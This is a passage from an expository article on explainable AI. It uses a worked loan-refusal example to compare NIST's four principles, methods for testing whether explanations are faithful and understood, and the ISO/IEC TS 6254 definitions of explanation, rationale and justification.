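Now she can see what counted against her and check the figures, but not why they count as they do. In this model one missed payment cancels out $16,000 of income, because 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and income is in units of $10,000. The letter gives no reason for that rate. The Center for Democracy & Technology had a similar worry about hiring software, which may weigh factors that merely correlate with traits in its training data. Employers and job seekers may be unable to judge whether those factors measure the ability to do the job. The Center therefore wanted explanations to help people judge whether a tool suits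 its purpose. Judging that for the loan model would require the design record and probably the bank's repayment statistics.

A letter about the bank's procedure would be different again:

> On 4 March, our software gave your application an approval probability of 0.40. A loan officer reviews only applications between 0.45 and 0.55, so no member of staff looked at yours before we refused it. You can ask for a review within 30 days, and the reviewer can overrule the software.

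This is useful if she thinks the bank has made a mistake, since she now knows that no person has checked the decision and that she can ask for someone to do so. It leaves out why her probability was 0.40. It also leaves out how often reviewers overrule the software, which she needs to know to judge whether a review is worth requesting.

All three letters are explanations under NIST's definition, so a bank that wanted to reveal as little as possible would probably send an applicant the first and withhold the arithmetic. A request for "an explanation of the process" does not prevent this, so anyone who bases a rule or contract on NIST's definition needs to specify which process they mean.

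Human review makes the senses harder to keep apart. The applicant with an income of $45,000 has a probability of about 0.46, so her file goes to a loan officer. The officer calls her employer, learns that her contract ends in June, and refuses the loan. The arithmetic still correctly accounts for the score, but it no longer gives the reason for the refusal. The officer's judgement is now part of both the decision process and the bank's procedure. If the officer had approved the loan, the bank's decision would have been an approval even though the model's output was a refusal. NIST defines output as what "a machine or system" produces or does, but it does not specify whether the officer is part of the system.

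The ICO says that if a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the organisation has to make clear how and why that person reached a judgement with the AI's help. *IBM Response to Draft NISTIR 8312, "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence"* (Montgomery and Rossi, 2020) complained that NIST's draft treated people and AI as separate categories and had little on decisions they make together, and asked for a section on the subject. The final report has no such section, although it keeps a chapter comparing human explanations with those of AI systems.

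### Agents and their logs

An AI agent works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and chooses each one based on what the earlier ones returned. In a comment on NIST's draft, Boggs pointed out that autonomous vehicles and robotic assistants do many things nobody has asked them to do, so their output cannot be just "the result of a query". The Future of Life Institute, also commenting on the draft, wanted an agent's output to include its whole stream of consequential actions. NIST's final definition covers actions, and its example of automated driving, where the output could be the navigation itself, is close to one the institute had proposed. But NIST did not adopt the word "consequential", so any action an agent takes in performing its task can be an output, however trivial.

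Suppose the bank replaces its scoring software with an agent that handles the whole application. The agent's log for the refused applicant contains five entries:

1. Read the application form. Income: $40,000.
2. Requested a credit record. The credit bureau returned two records under the same name.
3. Selected the record with two years of history and one missed payment.
4. Ran the loan formula. Score: −0.4.
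5. Sent a refusal.

Her own record is the other one, which also has two years of history but no missed payments. The agent would have approved the loan with that record. The arithmetic letter would still correctly explain how the formula reached −0.4, but it would omit the step that led to the denial.

The agent's choice of record can count as either process or output. It is part of the process if the applicant asks why the bank refused her, but it is an output that needs its own explanation if she asks why the agent picked that record. The original loan model produced only one result to ask about. With an agent, whether something is output or process depends on which action the question is about, so an explanation has to identify that action.

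A log can fit all three of the terms that Phillips and colleagues defined. It is arguably an output, because the agent produces it while performing its task. It is also part of the process, which in NIST's definition includes documentation about the system. And it is an explanation, because it is evidence related to the refusal. An agent that keeps a log therefore satisfies the Explanation principle automatically, since the principle requires only that a system contain such evidence.

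The log in this example is accurate, and an engineer reading it would soon suspect the third entry, but it does not record why the agent made that choice. The agent might have added a note, for instance that the address on the record seemed a better match. Such a note would be a language model's description of its own reasoning, which may not be how it actually chose. The entries that ordinary software writes automatically, such as the time of a request and the data that came back, do not depend on the model's description. They establish what the agent did and what information it had, but an investigator has to look further to find out why it made the choice.

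One way to test whether a step affected the result is to change it and see whether the result changes. This is easy in the example because the last two steps follow a fixed formula. An agent with more freedom might have responded to a different record by asking for a payslip or consulting a second bureau. The bank would then have to run the agent again from the third step, and a second run could take a different course even without the change. An agent that works for several hours can also leave a log of thousands of entries, which is thorough but too long to be of use to most applicants.

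Documentation written in advance has a different gap, because it may cover an agent's model but not the rest of the system. The standard that NIST outlined in September 2025 would cover datasets and models, as does the first public draft that followed. Two banks could build loan agents on the same language model, with one agent able to send refusals on its own and the other required to get a loan officer's approval first. Both banks could publish the same model documentation, which wouldn't show which agent acts alone. In its response to NIST's outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

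For the loan agent, such system-level documentation would list the tools it can use, the instructions the bank gave it and the actions it may take without approval. The log would show only that the agent chose the wrong record, but the documentation might show that the bank had given it no rule for choosing between two records with the same name, and that no employee would see the choice before the refusal went out.

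## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and understood

The reason in a letter or log can be false, or it can be true but not understood by the reader. NIST has a separate principle for each problem, Explanation Accuracy for the first and Meaningful for the second. Researchers also test for them separately, checking accuracy against the model and testing understanding with people.

### Accurate decisions and accurate explanations

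Suppose an applicant earns $60,000, has missed no payments and has eight years of credit history. The loan model gives her a score of 2.6 and an approval probability of 0.93, so the bank lends her the money. In time the bank learns whether that was the right decision, because she either repays the loan or defaults. The bank may also have told her why it approved her, truthfully or not. There are four possible combinations:

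| | The bank credits her income and credit history | The bank credits her stable job |
|---|---|---|
| She repays | Accurate decision, accurate explanation | Accurate decision, inaccurate explanation |
| She defaults | Inaccurate decision, accurate explanation | Inaccurate decision, inaccurate explanation |

The model has no input for employment, so the explanation in the right-hand column is false whatever she does. Someone has to examine or test the model to find this out, because her repayments are not evidence of whether the explanation was accurate.

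### Fidelity and its limits

One way to check a surrogate model is to measure its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the original system. Some researchers use "fidelity" more broadly to mean explanation accuracy in general. Phillips and colleagues describe this method as treating the original system's outputs as the correct answers and scoring the surrogate against them.

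A surrogate with high fidelity can still give the wrong reason for a model's decisions. Suppose another bank receives 1,000 applications from a city with two postcodes. Its model uses only the postcode, approving everyone in the north and refusing everyone in the south. An analyst who has the applicants' incomes but not their postcodes fits a surrogate that approves anyone earning at least $45,000.

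| | Income of at least $45,000 | Lower income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (the model approves) | 580 | 20 | 600 |
| South (the model refuses) | 30 | 370 | 400 |

The surrogate agrees with the model on 580 northern and 370 southern applicants, or 950 out of 1,000, which is a fidelity of 95%. But if the bank told one of those 370 southerners that her income was too low, she might find a better-paid job, apply again and get another refusal.

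The surrogate agrees with the model only because income and postcode are correlated in this city. The analyst could remove that correlation by shuffling the incomes, so that each applicant keeps her postcode but gets the income of someone picked at random. The surrogate would then agree with the model on about 52% of applicants (0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.39), which is little better than a coin toss.

A dishonest developer can prepare for tests that use made-up applicants. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Dylan Slack and others, who built a classifier that treats realistic inputs differently from the slightly altered ones that tools such as LIME generate. A lender could similarly decide real applications by postcode but test queries by income.

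### The deletion test

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that mattered, deleting those inputs should change the output. For an image classifier, the test works like this:

1. Rank the parts of the image by the importance that the explanation gives them.
2. Delete the top-ranked part and run the classifier again.
3. Record how far its confidence in the original answer has fallen.
4. Continue down the ranking, and compare the results with those from deleting parts at random.

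In 2016, Wojciech Samek and colleagues tested explanations by gradually deleting the pixels that each explanation marked as most important and measuring how much the classification score changed.

A model usually needs some value for every input, so "deleting" an input means replacing it, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. The approved applicant has an income of $60,000 and eight years of credit history. If the tester replaces deleted inputs with zero, her score falls by 3.0 without her income and by 1.6 without her credit history, so an explanation that ranks income first does better. If the tester instead uses the average applicant's $50,000 and five years, her score falls by 0.5 and 0.6, and an explanation that ranks credit history first does better.

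Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, encountered this problem with a classifier that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared seven methods of making saliency maps, which highlight the regions that supposedly influenced a classifier. On 116 test scans, they deleted regions in order of importance, 5% at a time, and calculated the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A lower area is better because it means confidence fell sooner. The table gives the results for three of the methods and for random deletion.

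| Order of deletion | Painted black | Painted white | Painted in the scan's darkest shade | Blocked from the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps did hardly better than random deletion, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, so it probably disrupted the classifier wherever it was placed. Blocking regions from the computation avoided this problem, and the better maps then stood out clearly. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changed with the replacement, but the evidence for a change at the top is weak because the confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap in every column of the results table.

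The experiment also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on how a map looks. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues illustrate, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both highlighted the lesion, but Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse. Yet Grad-CAM did much better in the deletion test. The classifier was right about only 57% of the test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because an explanation of a mistaken diagnosis can still be accurate, but the ranking might be different for a stronger classifier.

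### The retraining test

In a deletion test, a classifier's confidence may fall only because it has never seen an image with holes in it. To deal with this, the retraining test also deletes the top-ranked parts from all the training images. The tester then trains a new model on the altered images and measures its decision accuracy. If accuracy falls much further than it does after random deletions, the top-ranked parts carry useful information.

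Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark in 2019 for testing how accurate explanations are. Poolpol and colleagues reported that several explanation methods did about as badly as random rankings.

Retraining a model without a feature tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a bank's model uses only postcodes to make decisions, and the bank trains a new model on those decisions with the postcodes left out. The new model could use income instead and reproduce 95% of the decisions. The result would wrongly suggest that postcodes hardly mattered to the old model.

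### The randomisation test

Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a more basic check in 2018, which tests whether an explanation depends on the trained model at all. The tester explains one output of the trained model, replaces the model's weights with random numbers and explains the same input again. Randomising the weights destroys what the model has learned, so if the two explanations look alike, neither can have depended much on it. In another version, the tester shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new model on the shuffled data and compares its explanations with the original model's. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency methods were insensitive to the model's weights or to the labels.

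If the bank put random weights into the loan model's formula, the table of contributions for the refused applicant would change completely, so the table passes the test. A form letter sent to everyone with the reason "your income was too low" fails because it would stay the same.

Passing the test does not prove much, however, because a faulty program that reversed the sign of every contribution would also give new numbers for new weights. It would pass even though it would list the applicant's missed payment as having helped her.

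### How far researchers trust these tests

Two accuracy tests can give opposite results for the same pair of explanations. For example, a scoring rule might give six points to anyone with a high income or a guarantor, with nothing extra for having both, and two points for a long credit history. An applicant with all three scores eight. Letter A gives her income as the reason for her score, and letter B gives her credit history.

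| Test | Letter A (income) | Letter B (credit history) | Better letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the named input: how many points does she lose? | 0 | 2 | B |
| Keep only the named input: how many points does she have? | 6 | 2 | A |

Researchers call the first test comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that a third test can contradict either of them. The third test checks whether an attribution correctly predicts how the score changes when the inputs change.

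Shanklin and colleagues think explanations are often ambiguous, so they do not conclude that one of the tests is wrong. "Because of your income" could mean that the applicant would have scored lower without her income, or that her income was enough for a high score. The right test depends on which meaning applies, and that depends on what people will use the explanation for.

Shanklin and colleagues use the US refusal letter as their example. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the refused applicant with an approved one and reports the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open. One purpose of the letter is to help people see where they fell short, so it seems natural to ask whether a better figure for the named factor would have improved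 the score. That question is closer to the removal test than to the keep-only test.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test is whether the contributions add up to the difference between two outputs, but some methods always pass because they guarantee this result. Both lists of reasons for the refused applicant passed this way, so the test could not have helped the bank choose between them.

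Deletion tests are harder to interpret for language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the tests are unreliable for these models, partly because a model may answer from what it learned in training even when the tester masks part of the question. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual scores may penalise some explanation methods unfairly, because the test removes different amounts of information for different methods, and proposes a correction.

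*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead proposes conditions that developers can build into a model's training. One condition, agreement, requires the attribution scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changing the input or a concept inside the model. Another, validity, rules out comparisons with inputs unlike the model's usual data, such as the scans with black patches.

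Current tests are better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. Failing the randomisation test is strong evidence against an explanation, but failing a deletion test is more ambiguous because the model may have had a substitute for the deleted input, as the scoring rule had in the guarantor. A deletion score is also hard to interpret unless the tester reports how they replaced the inputs and how well random deletion did.

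### Counterfactuals that reveal no inner workings

So far, an accurate explanation has meant one that correctly describes how a model used its inputs. Wachter and colleagues argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people affected by a decision do not need such a description. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time. In their view, a counterfactual can do this by stating how the decision depends on facts outside the model, such as income.

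They had several reasons for leaving the model closed. Large networks already had more than ten million adjustable values, while human working memory holds around seven items. A simplified local model requires a trade-off among how closely it matches the original, how easy it is to understand and how many cases it covers. Lenders also have an interest in keeping their models secret.

Wachter and colleagues tested this approach on a small network, with 941 weights, that they trained to predict first-year law school grades from race, an entrance exam score and an earlier grade average. One student had an exam score of 30.5, a grade average of 3.3 and a below-average prediction, and they searched for the smallest change that would raise the prediction to average.

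The researchers' first attempt changed the student's race to −0.65, although only 0 and 1 were meaningful. When they allowed only those two values, the answer was an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4. After they adjusted for the different scales of the two figures, the exam score rose to 33.0 and the grade average stayed the same. The network was the same each time, so the advice to the student depended on how the researchers measured the size of a change.

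For a counterfactual to be true, the changed input must actually produce the stated output. Testers can check this by running the model, and most measure the share of counterfactuals that succeed, according to an overview of evaluation metrics by DFKI, a German AI research centre. For a southern applicant to the bank that decides by postcode, "you would have got the loan with an income of $60,000" fails the check, while "you would have got the loan if you had lived in the north" passes. The second counterfactual gives the real reason, which the surrogate missed, and finding it doesn't require inspecting the model's internals.

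NIST's final report seems to get this argument backwards. It says Wachter and colleagues argue that "explanations do need to meet the explanation accuracy property". The word "not" is probably missing after "do". Their paper doesn't require explanations to reflect a system's inner workings, and it offers counterfactuals as a way to avoid describing them. The NIST report itself goes on to report the claim that counterfactuals are sufficient and notes that they need not reveal how a system works.

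Wachter and colleagues require a counterfactual to be true of the model's outputs, so the sentence would be a little too strong even with "not" restored. A true counterfactual would not have met the draft's version of Explanation Accuracy, because it does not describe how the system generated its output. It may meet the final version, since an income below $48,000 could reasonably count as the reason for refusing the applicant who earns $40,000.

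Critics have challenged both the usefulness and the secrecy of counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation also needs the causal equation behind the examples. A loan applicant who knows only that $48,000 would have been enough can't tell whether $45,000 and another year of credit history would also have been enough. With the loan formula, she could work out that they would.

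*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that giving people more, and more varied, explanations will eventually risk revealing the model. Each exact counterfactual for the loan model gives a point on the pass mark, and three such points are enough to work out which applicants the model approves, provided they don't lie on one line.

### How researchers measure understanding

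An accurate explanation is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. Phillips and colleagues review several ways to find out whether people have understood one. The loan model gives an example of each:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output | An applicant earns $70,000, has missed two payments and has one year of history. Will the bank approve him? (Yes, because he scores 0.1.) |
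| Predicting the output after a change | He misses another payment. Will the bank still approve him? (No, because he now scores −0.7.) |
| Doing a task | Does a loan officer who sees explanations catch more of the model's mistakes than one who doesn't? |
| Rating satisfaction | How satisfied are you with this explanation? |

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative, as the experiments with placebic explanations showed. Trust is also a poor measure. In comments on NIST's draft, the Center for Data Innovation (2020) cited an experiment by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues, who varied the accuracy of decisions and explanations and found that explanations could lower trust. Sometimes lower trust is the right reaction. A person who learns that a bank decides by postcode may trust it less because they understood the explanation.

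The other measures can also disagree with one another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first experiment, 998 people saw one of four versions of the model, and another 252 had no model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. All four versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

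After practicing on ten apartments, participants assessed twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

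People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by that measure they understood it best. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's mistaken price for the apartment with three bathrooms. Their estimates stayed closer to that price than those of people who did not see the weights (p = 0.003).

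A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave much the same results. In the fourth, the difference in correcting mistakes almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, so people who saw the weights had probably missed the odd layout because they had too much to read. People who saw all eight weights also had the most difficulty guessing the model's predictions.

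Phillips and colleagues summarise the study as showing that people could predict a less transparent model better than a more transparent one. That is true of the eight-feature model, but seeing the weights helped people predict the two-feature one.

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers pricing apartments with a simple formula, so experts or people with more at stake might behave differently. Usable reasons did help in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, but that experiment measured what people had learned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well people used a model in front of them, and an explanation could succeed at one and fail at the other.

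### Whether accuracy and understanding must compete

Phillips and colleagues expect some tension between making an explanation accurate and making it understandable. They give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in technical detail to a colleague, gives an undergraduate the main points and tells friends something simpler still. An accurate, detailed explanation may be hard for some people to use, and a clear, simple one may not fully describe the system, so they allow for different measures of accuracy. Martens and colleagues similarly note that detail useful to developers may overwhelm users, while a simplified version may not satisfy regulators.

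All of the professor's versions can be true, though the shorter ones are less complete. Similarly, "Your missed payment took 0.8 off your score" is true of the refused applicant, although it omits her income and credit history. Such an explanation is inaccurate only if the measure of accuracy also penalises omissions.

The apartment experiments support this. Everyone who saw a model's weights had a complete and accurate account of it, whether it used two features or eight. People understood the two-feature model best and the eight-feature model worst, yet the two predicted prices almost equally well. A designer who chose the smaller model would have made it easier to understand with almost no loss of accuracy in the explanation or the predictions. This is Rudin's argument for readable models, and it applies wherever a small model performs well enough.

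When only a large network can do the task, people need a simplified account of it, and the three-way trade-off that Wachter and colleagues describe is hard to avoid. The designer then has to decide what to leave out. Phillips and colleagues cite Leilani Gilpin and others, who hold that trade-offs must not obscure a system's key limitations, and Adrian Weller, who asks that explanations convey a true understanding "without hiding important details".

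Which details matter depends partly on what the reader will do next. The applicant who earns $40,000 can ignore most of the loan formula if the bank tells her that $48,000 would have been enough. If she applies again with that income and nothing else has changed, the same model will approve her. If the bank tells a southern applicant that her income was too low, that explanation is just as short and clear, but it leaves out her postcode, and no pay rise will get her the loan.

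## Two official definitions that differ from the four principles

In April 2021, five months before the final version of the four principles, NIST published a definition of explanation narrower than the one behind them. The report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367; Broniatowski, 2021), separates explanation from interpretation, two words that computer scientists often use interchangeably. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. NIST later built this distinction into its main guidance on AI risk. In 2025 two international standards bodies published a third definition, which doesn't make the distinction.

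### A warning light and a rejected tenant

Broniatowski's shortest example is the "check engine" light in a car. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The driver can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about fuel flow, but finding the cause takes a specialised tool and a mechanic who can read the code it returns.

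His longer example is an algorithm that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. Like the loan model, it is a logistic regression. To explain the rejection, an analyst puts the applicant's figures into the equation, calculates a probability of success and finds that it is below the threshold. This explanation need not single out any one fact, although an analyst who can read the equation might notice that rental history contributed most. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history. The applicant can understand this without knowing anything about machine learning, and can see that they need to establish a rental history.

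For the refused loan applicant, the explanation would be the letter that added up her score to −0.4. An interpretation might read:

> You narrowly missed our standard because you have a short credit history and one missed payment. If your income stays the same and you miss no more payments, you would qualify in two years.

Getting from the first letter to the second requires choosing whom to compare the applicant with, a choice Broniatowski does not discuss. The second letter compares her with the average applicant, but a comparison with the average approved applicant would have put her income first.

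Explanation and interpretation can also overlap. In Broniatowski's example, a person explains the rental decision by saying that the applicant has no rental history and that such applicants are riskier because there is no evidence that they pay on time. He calls this a causal explanation, but the claim about risk is background knowledge about tenants, which he elsewhere assigns to interpretation.

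A medical example shows the difference between explanation and interpretation more clearly. A system estimates from a patient's symptoms that the probability of a bacterial illness is 5–10%, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation describes how the system multiplied each symptom by its coefficient and added up the results to reach that estimate. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause uncomfortable side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. These are good reasons for the recommendation, but the model did not use most of them in its calculation. Its inputs are symptoms such as a sore throat and a cough, and none measures side effects or resistance.

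Broniatowski bases the distinction on psychological research suggesting that people hold information in mind both as exact detail and as a "gist", a simple version that keeps the difference that matters, and that they prefer to decide from the gist. For an approval probability of 0.40, the gist is "not quite good enough". People also differ in how much detail they want, so he recommends tailoring a system's output to its users.

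### "What", "how" and "why"

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of what its designers built it to do. The distinction and some of the wording come from Broniatowski. NIST adds transparency as a third property and pairs each property with a question. The answers below use the case of the refused applicant.

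| Property | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | On 4 March, a model built from 12,000 earlier loans refused her application |
| Explainability | How did the system make the decision? | Her contributions added up to −0.4, and the model approves scores of zero or more |
| Interpretability | Why did it make the decision, and what does that mean for her? | She was slightly too risky for the bank, and two more years of credit history would be enough |

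Unlike the four principles, the framework places under transparency the documentation of design decisions, training data, intended uses and who is responsible for deployment. By that standard, a bank that published a model card but sent applicants only the word "Refused" would be transparent without having explained its decision. Microsoft had asked for roughly this division in its comments on NIST's draft of the four principles.

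"How" and "why" are harder to distinguish. "Your missed payment took 0.8 off your score" describes how the model reached its result, but most people would also accept it as a reason the bank refused her. Broniatowski treats explanation and interpretation as descriptions at different levels of abstraction. One of his diagrams arranges a loan recommender in levels, each carrying out a function set by the level above. On that view, one statement can answer both questions. The rule that missed payments lower the score is part of how the bank finds people who will repay, and it is also why the formula contains −0.8.

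In the framework, NIST advises managing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, and then cites both reports in a single parenthesis. It thus cites the four principles in support of interpretability, although Phillips and colleagues had used the word "explanation" for the reason behind an output.

### Whether NIST's two definitions fit together

The definitions are largely compatible. Anything Broniatowski calls an explanation also meets the definition used by Phillips and colleagues, since a description of the mechanism is reasoning related to an output. Most of what he calls interpretations also meet it, as evidence or support. One can therefore read "explanation" in the four principles as covering both of his terms.

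Interpretation is different from the Meaningful principle. An applicant who can add will understand every line of the arithmetic letter, so the letter is meaningful to her, but she may still not know whether to wait, look for a better-paid job or try another bank. The driver, by contrast, knows what to do without understanding why the light came on.

The reports also differ on who explanations are for. Phillips and colleagues want an explanation to suit its intended audience, which can include customers. Broniatowski thinks explanations are typically more appropriate for technical practitioners, and expects users without that expertise to find them confusing. Suppose a regulator told the bank to "give every refused customer an explanation". Under the four principles, the bank should write a letter the customer can follow, but under NISTIR 8367 it would have to send the arithmetic, which Broniatowski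 would not recommend for most customers. The framework reduces this conflict a little by advising that descriptions of how a system works should fit the user's role, knowledge and skill.

The definitions also differ on whether an explanation must be accurate. In his abstract, Broniatowski defines explanation as the ability to "accurately describe" the mechanism, so a letter that wrongly gave employment stability as the reason would not be an explanation. In the body of the report, he writes that explanations "seek to describe" the mechanism, which would include failed attempts. The framework's "representation" leaves this open, because a representation can be wrong. Only the four principles address the question directly, by making accuracy a separate test.

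Interpretations have no such test. Broniatowski justifies them by the system's purpose, which can mislead people, as in the example of the bank that decides by postcode. If the bank writes to a southern applicant that it refused her because of her income, that reason fits the purpose of lending, uses an idea she knows and gives her something to do, but it is false. The interpretation of the rental algorithm avoids this problem because that model does use rental history. An interpretation is safe to act on only if someone has checked it against the mechanism, so an applicant who receives only an interpretation still depends on someone else having the explanation.

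### The framework's revision

NIST is revising the framework, which could in principle settle its vocabulary. The main page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice of the revision in June 2026. In August the introductory page, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), still described a new version as "in progress" and said the work stemmed from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The named changes are to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes affects the definitions of explainability and interpretability, so the 2023 wording stands for now.

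According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a White House order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

International standards could also lead NIST to change its explanation terms. NIST has promised to keep aligning the framework with applicable international standards, and the newest international document on explainability rejects the distinction between explainability and interpretability.

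### The ISO/IEC chain of terms

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. In September 2025, they published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). INCITS, a US standards committee, has adopted it unchanged as a national document (INCITS, 2026).

ISO/IEC says in its introduction that terminology in the field is inconsistent, and it uses "explainability" as an umbrella term so that the guidance will be useful whichever word a regulator has chosen. It acknowledges that some people call the same concept "interpretability" and use "explainability" for something else, but declines to make that distinction.

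ISO/IEC charges 204 Swiss francs for the full text, but the definitions appear in a free sample. Apart from punctuation, the published definitions in the table below match those in a draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025. Both versions have the same wrong cross-reference in the definition of "decision process", which mentions outcomes but gives the clause number for "output".

Each term builds on earlier ones:

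| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | In the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the system produces to fulfil its task for a given input | The refusal |
| Outcome | An option the system considers, or candidate decision | Approve or refuse |
| Output | Any data the system returns, including the decision | The refusal, the probability of 0.40 and any automatic letter |
| Decision process | The steps and criteria for choosing a decision among the outcomes | The formula and the cut-off |
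| Behaviour | Any observable effect of the decision process | This refusal, or the share of all applicants refused |
| Cause | A circumstance that can lead to a decision | Her missed payment |
| Rationale | Information, or analysis of it, on which the system based a decision | The missed payment took 0.8 off her score |
| Justification | Information, or analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose a decision | See below |

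An explanation is then a rationale or justification expressed "in a way that humans can understand". It can concern one decision or the system as a whole.

ISO/IEC uses "output" and "outcome" differently from Phillips and colleagues. For Phillips and colleagues, an output can be the outcome of a task, so the refusal is both an output and an outcome. For ISO/IEC, the outcomes include the approval that the applicant did not get. ISO/IEC also counts data returned to explain a decision as output, so an explanation that the system sends with its decision is part of its output.

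The ISO/IEC version of "process" is narrower than NIST's. It covers only the steps and criteria by which the system chooses. The specification puts design choices and data sources under transparency, which it excludes from explainability. So a record of where the bank got its 12,000 loans would not be an explanation, but a page listing the model's three inputs and their weights would, because it identifies causes that can affect the model's decisions in general.

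### Rationale and justification

A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system when it made that decision. A justification only has to be "sufficient to choose a given decision" among the possible outcomes, with no assumption about what affected the system.

The loan model always uses all three inputs, so the difference is easier to see in a system that checks its rules in order. Suppose another bank's software first refuses anyone with three or more missed payments, then refuses any remaining applicant who earns less than $20,000. An applicant with four missed payments and an income of $15,000 fails the first check, and the software stops before reading her income.

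The rationale is her four missed payments. Her low income is a justification, because it would have been enough to refuse her under the bank's rules. If the bank writes to her that "your income is below our $20,000 minimum", that is true, easy to understand, and counts as an explanation under TS 6254. But if she finds a job paying $25,000 and applies again, the software will still refuse her because of her missed payments.

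Phillips and colleagues would also call the letter an explanation, but they could fault it under Explanation Accuracy because it does not reflect the reason for the output. ISO/IEC defines only one measure of accuracy among its terms, "behavioural accuracy", which compares the decisions an explanation leads to with those the system makes. The letter does well on this measure because the income rule and the software both refuse her. The previous section's surrogate also does well, since it matched most of the postcode bank's decisions, though for the wrong reason.

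What else could count as a justification depends on a note to the definition. Suppose the original refused applicant had changed jobs four times in a year. A cautious loan officer might think that sufficient for a refusal, which is all the main definition requires. But under the note, a justification also identifies causes, meaning circumstances that can lead to the decision. Job changes cannot lead the loan model to refuse anyone, because it has no input for them. On this stricter reading, the bank could not cite them, though the other bank could still cite the income it never read.

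Justifications have reasonable uses. ISO/IEC observes that people who use an AI system often want to justify their own actions to others, and one of its scenarios has a doctor telling a patient about a serious illness. If a diagnostic tool was right, the patient may care more about the medical evidence for the diagnosis than about which pixels of a scan influenced the tool. The specification also allows explanations for an end user, such as a loan applicant, to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Where several paths lead from the input to the result, an explanation can focus on the aspects the user can change.

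This suits some of the objectives in TS 6254 better than others. ISO/IEC intends explainability to help people identify the causes of an incorrect decision, ensure that the system decided for the right reasons, and strengthen confidence in it. A justification can strengthen confidence, but it cannot show that the system decided for the right reasons, because it may omit the actual reasons for the decision.

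Credit law is stricter on this point. Regulation B and the EU court's judgment on automated credit assessment both require an account of what actually went into the decision, which ISO/IEC calls a rationale. A lender that explains a refusal with a justification could follow TS 6254 and still break either rule.

### Understanding as part of the definition

ISO/IEC's definition requires an explanation to be understandable, while NIST makes that a separate requirement, the Meaningful principle. If nobody could understand an account of the refusal, Phillips and colleagues would call it a bad explanation, but under ISO/IEC's definition it would not be an explanation at all.

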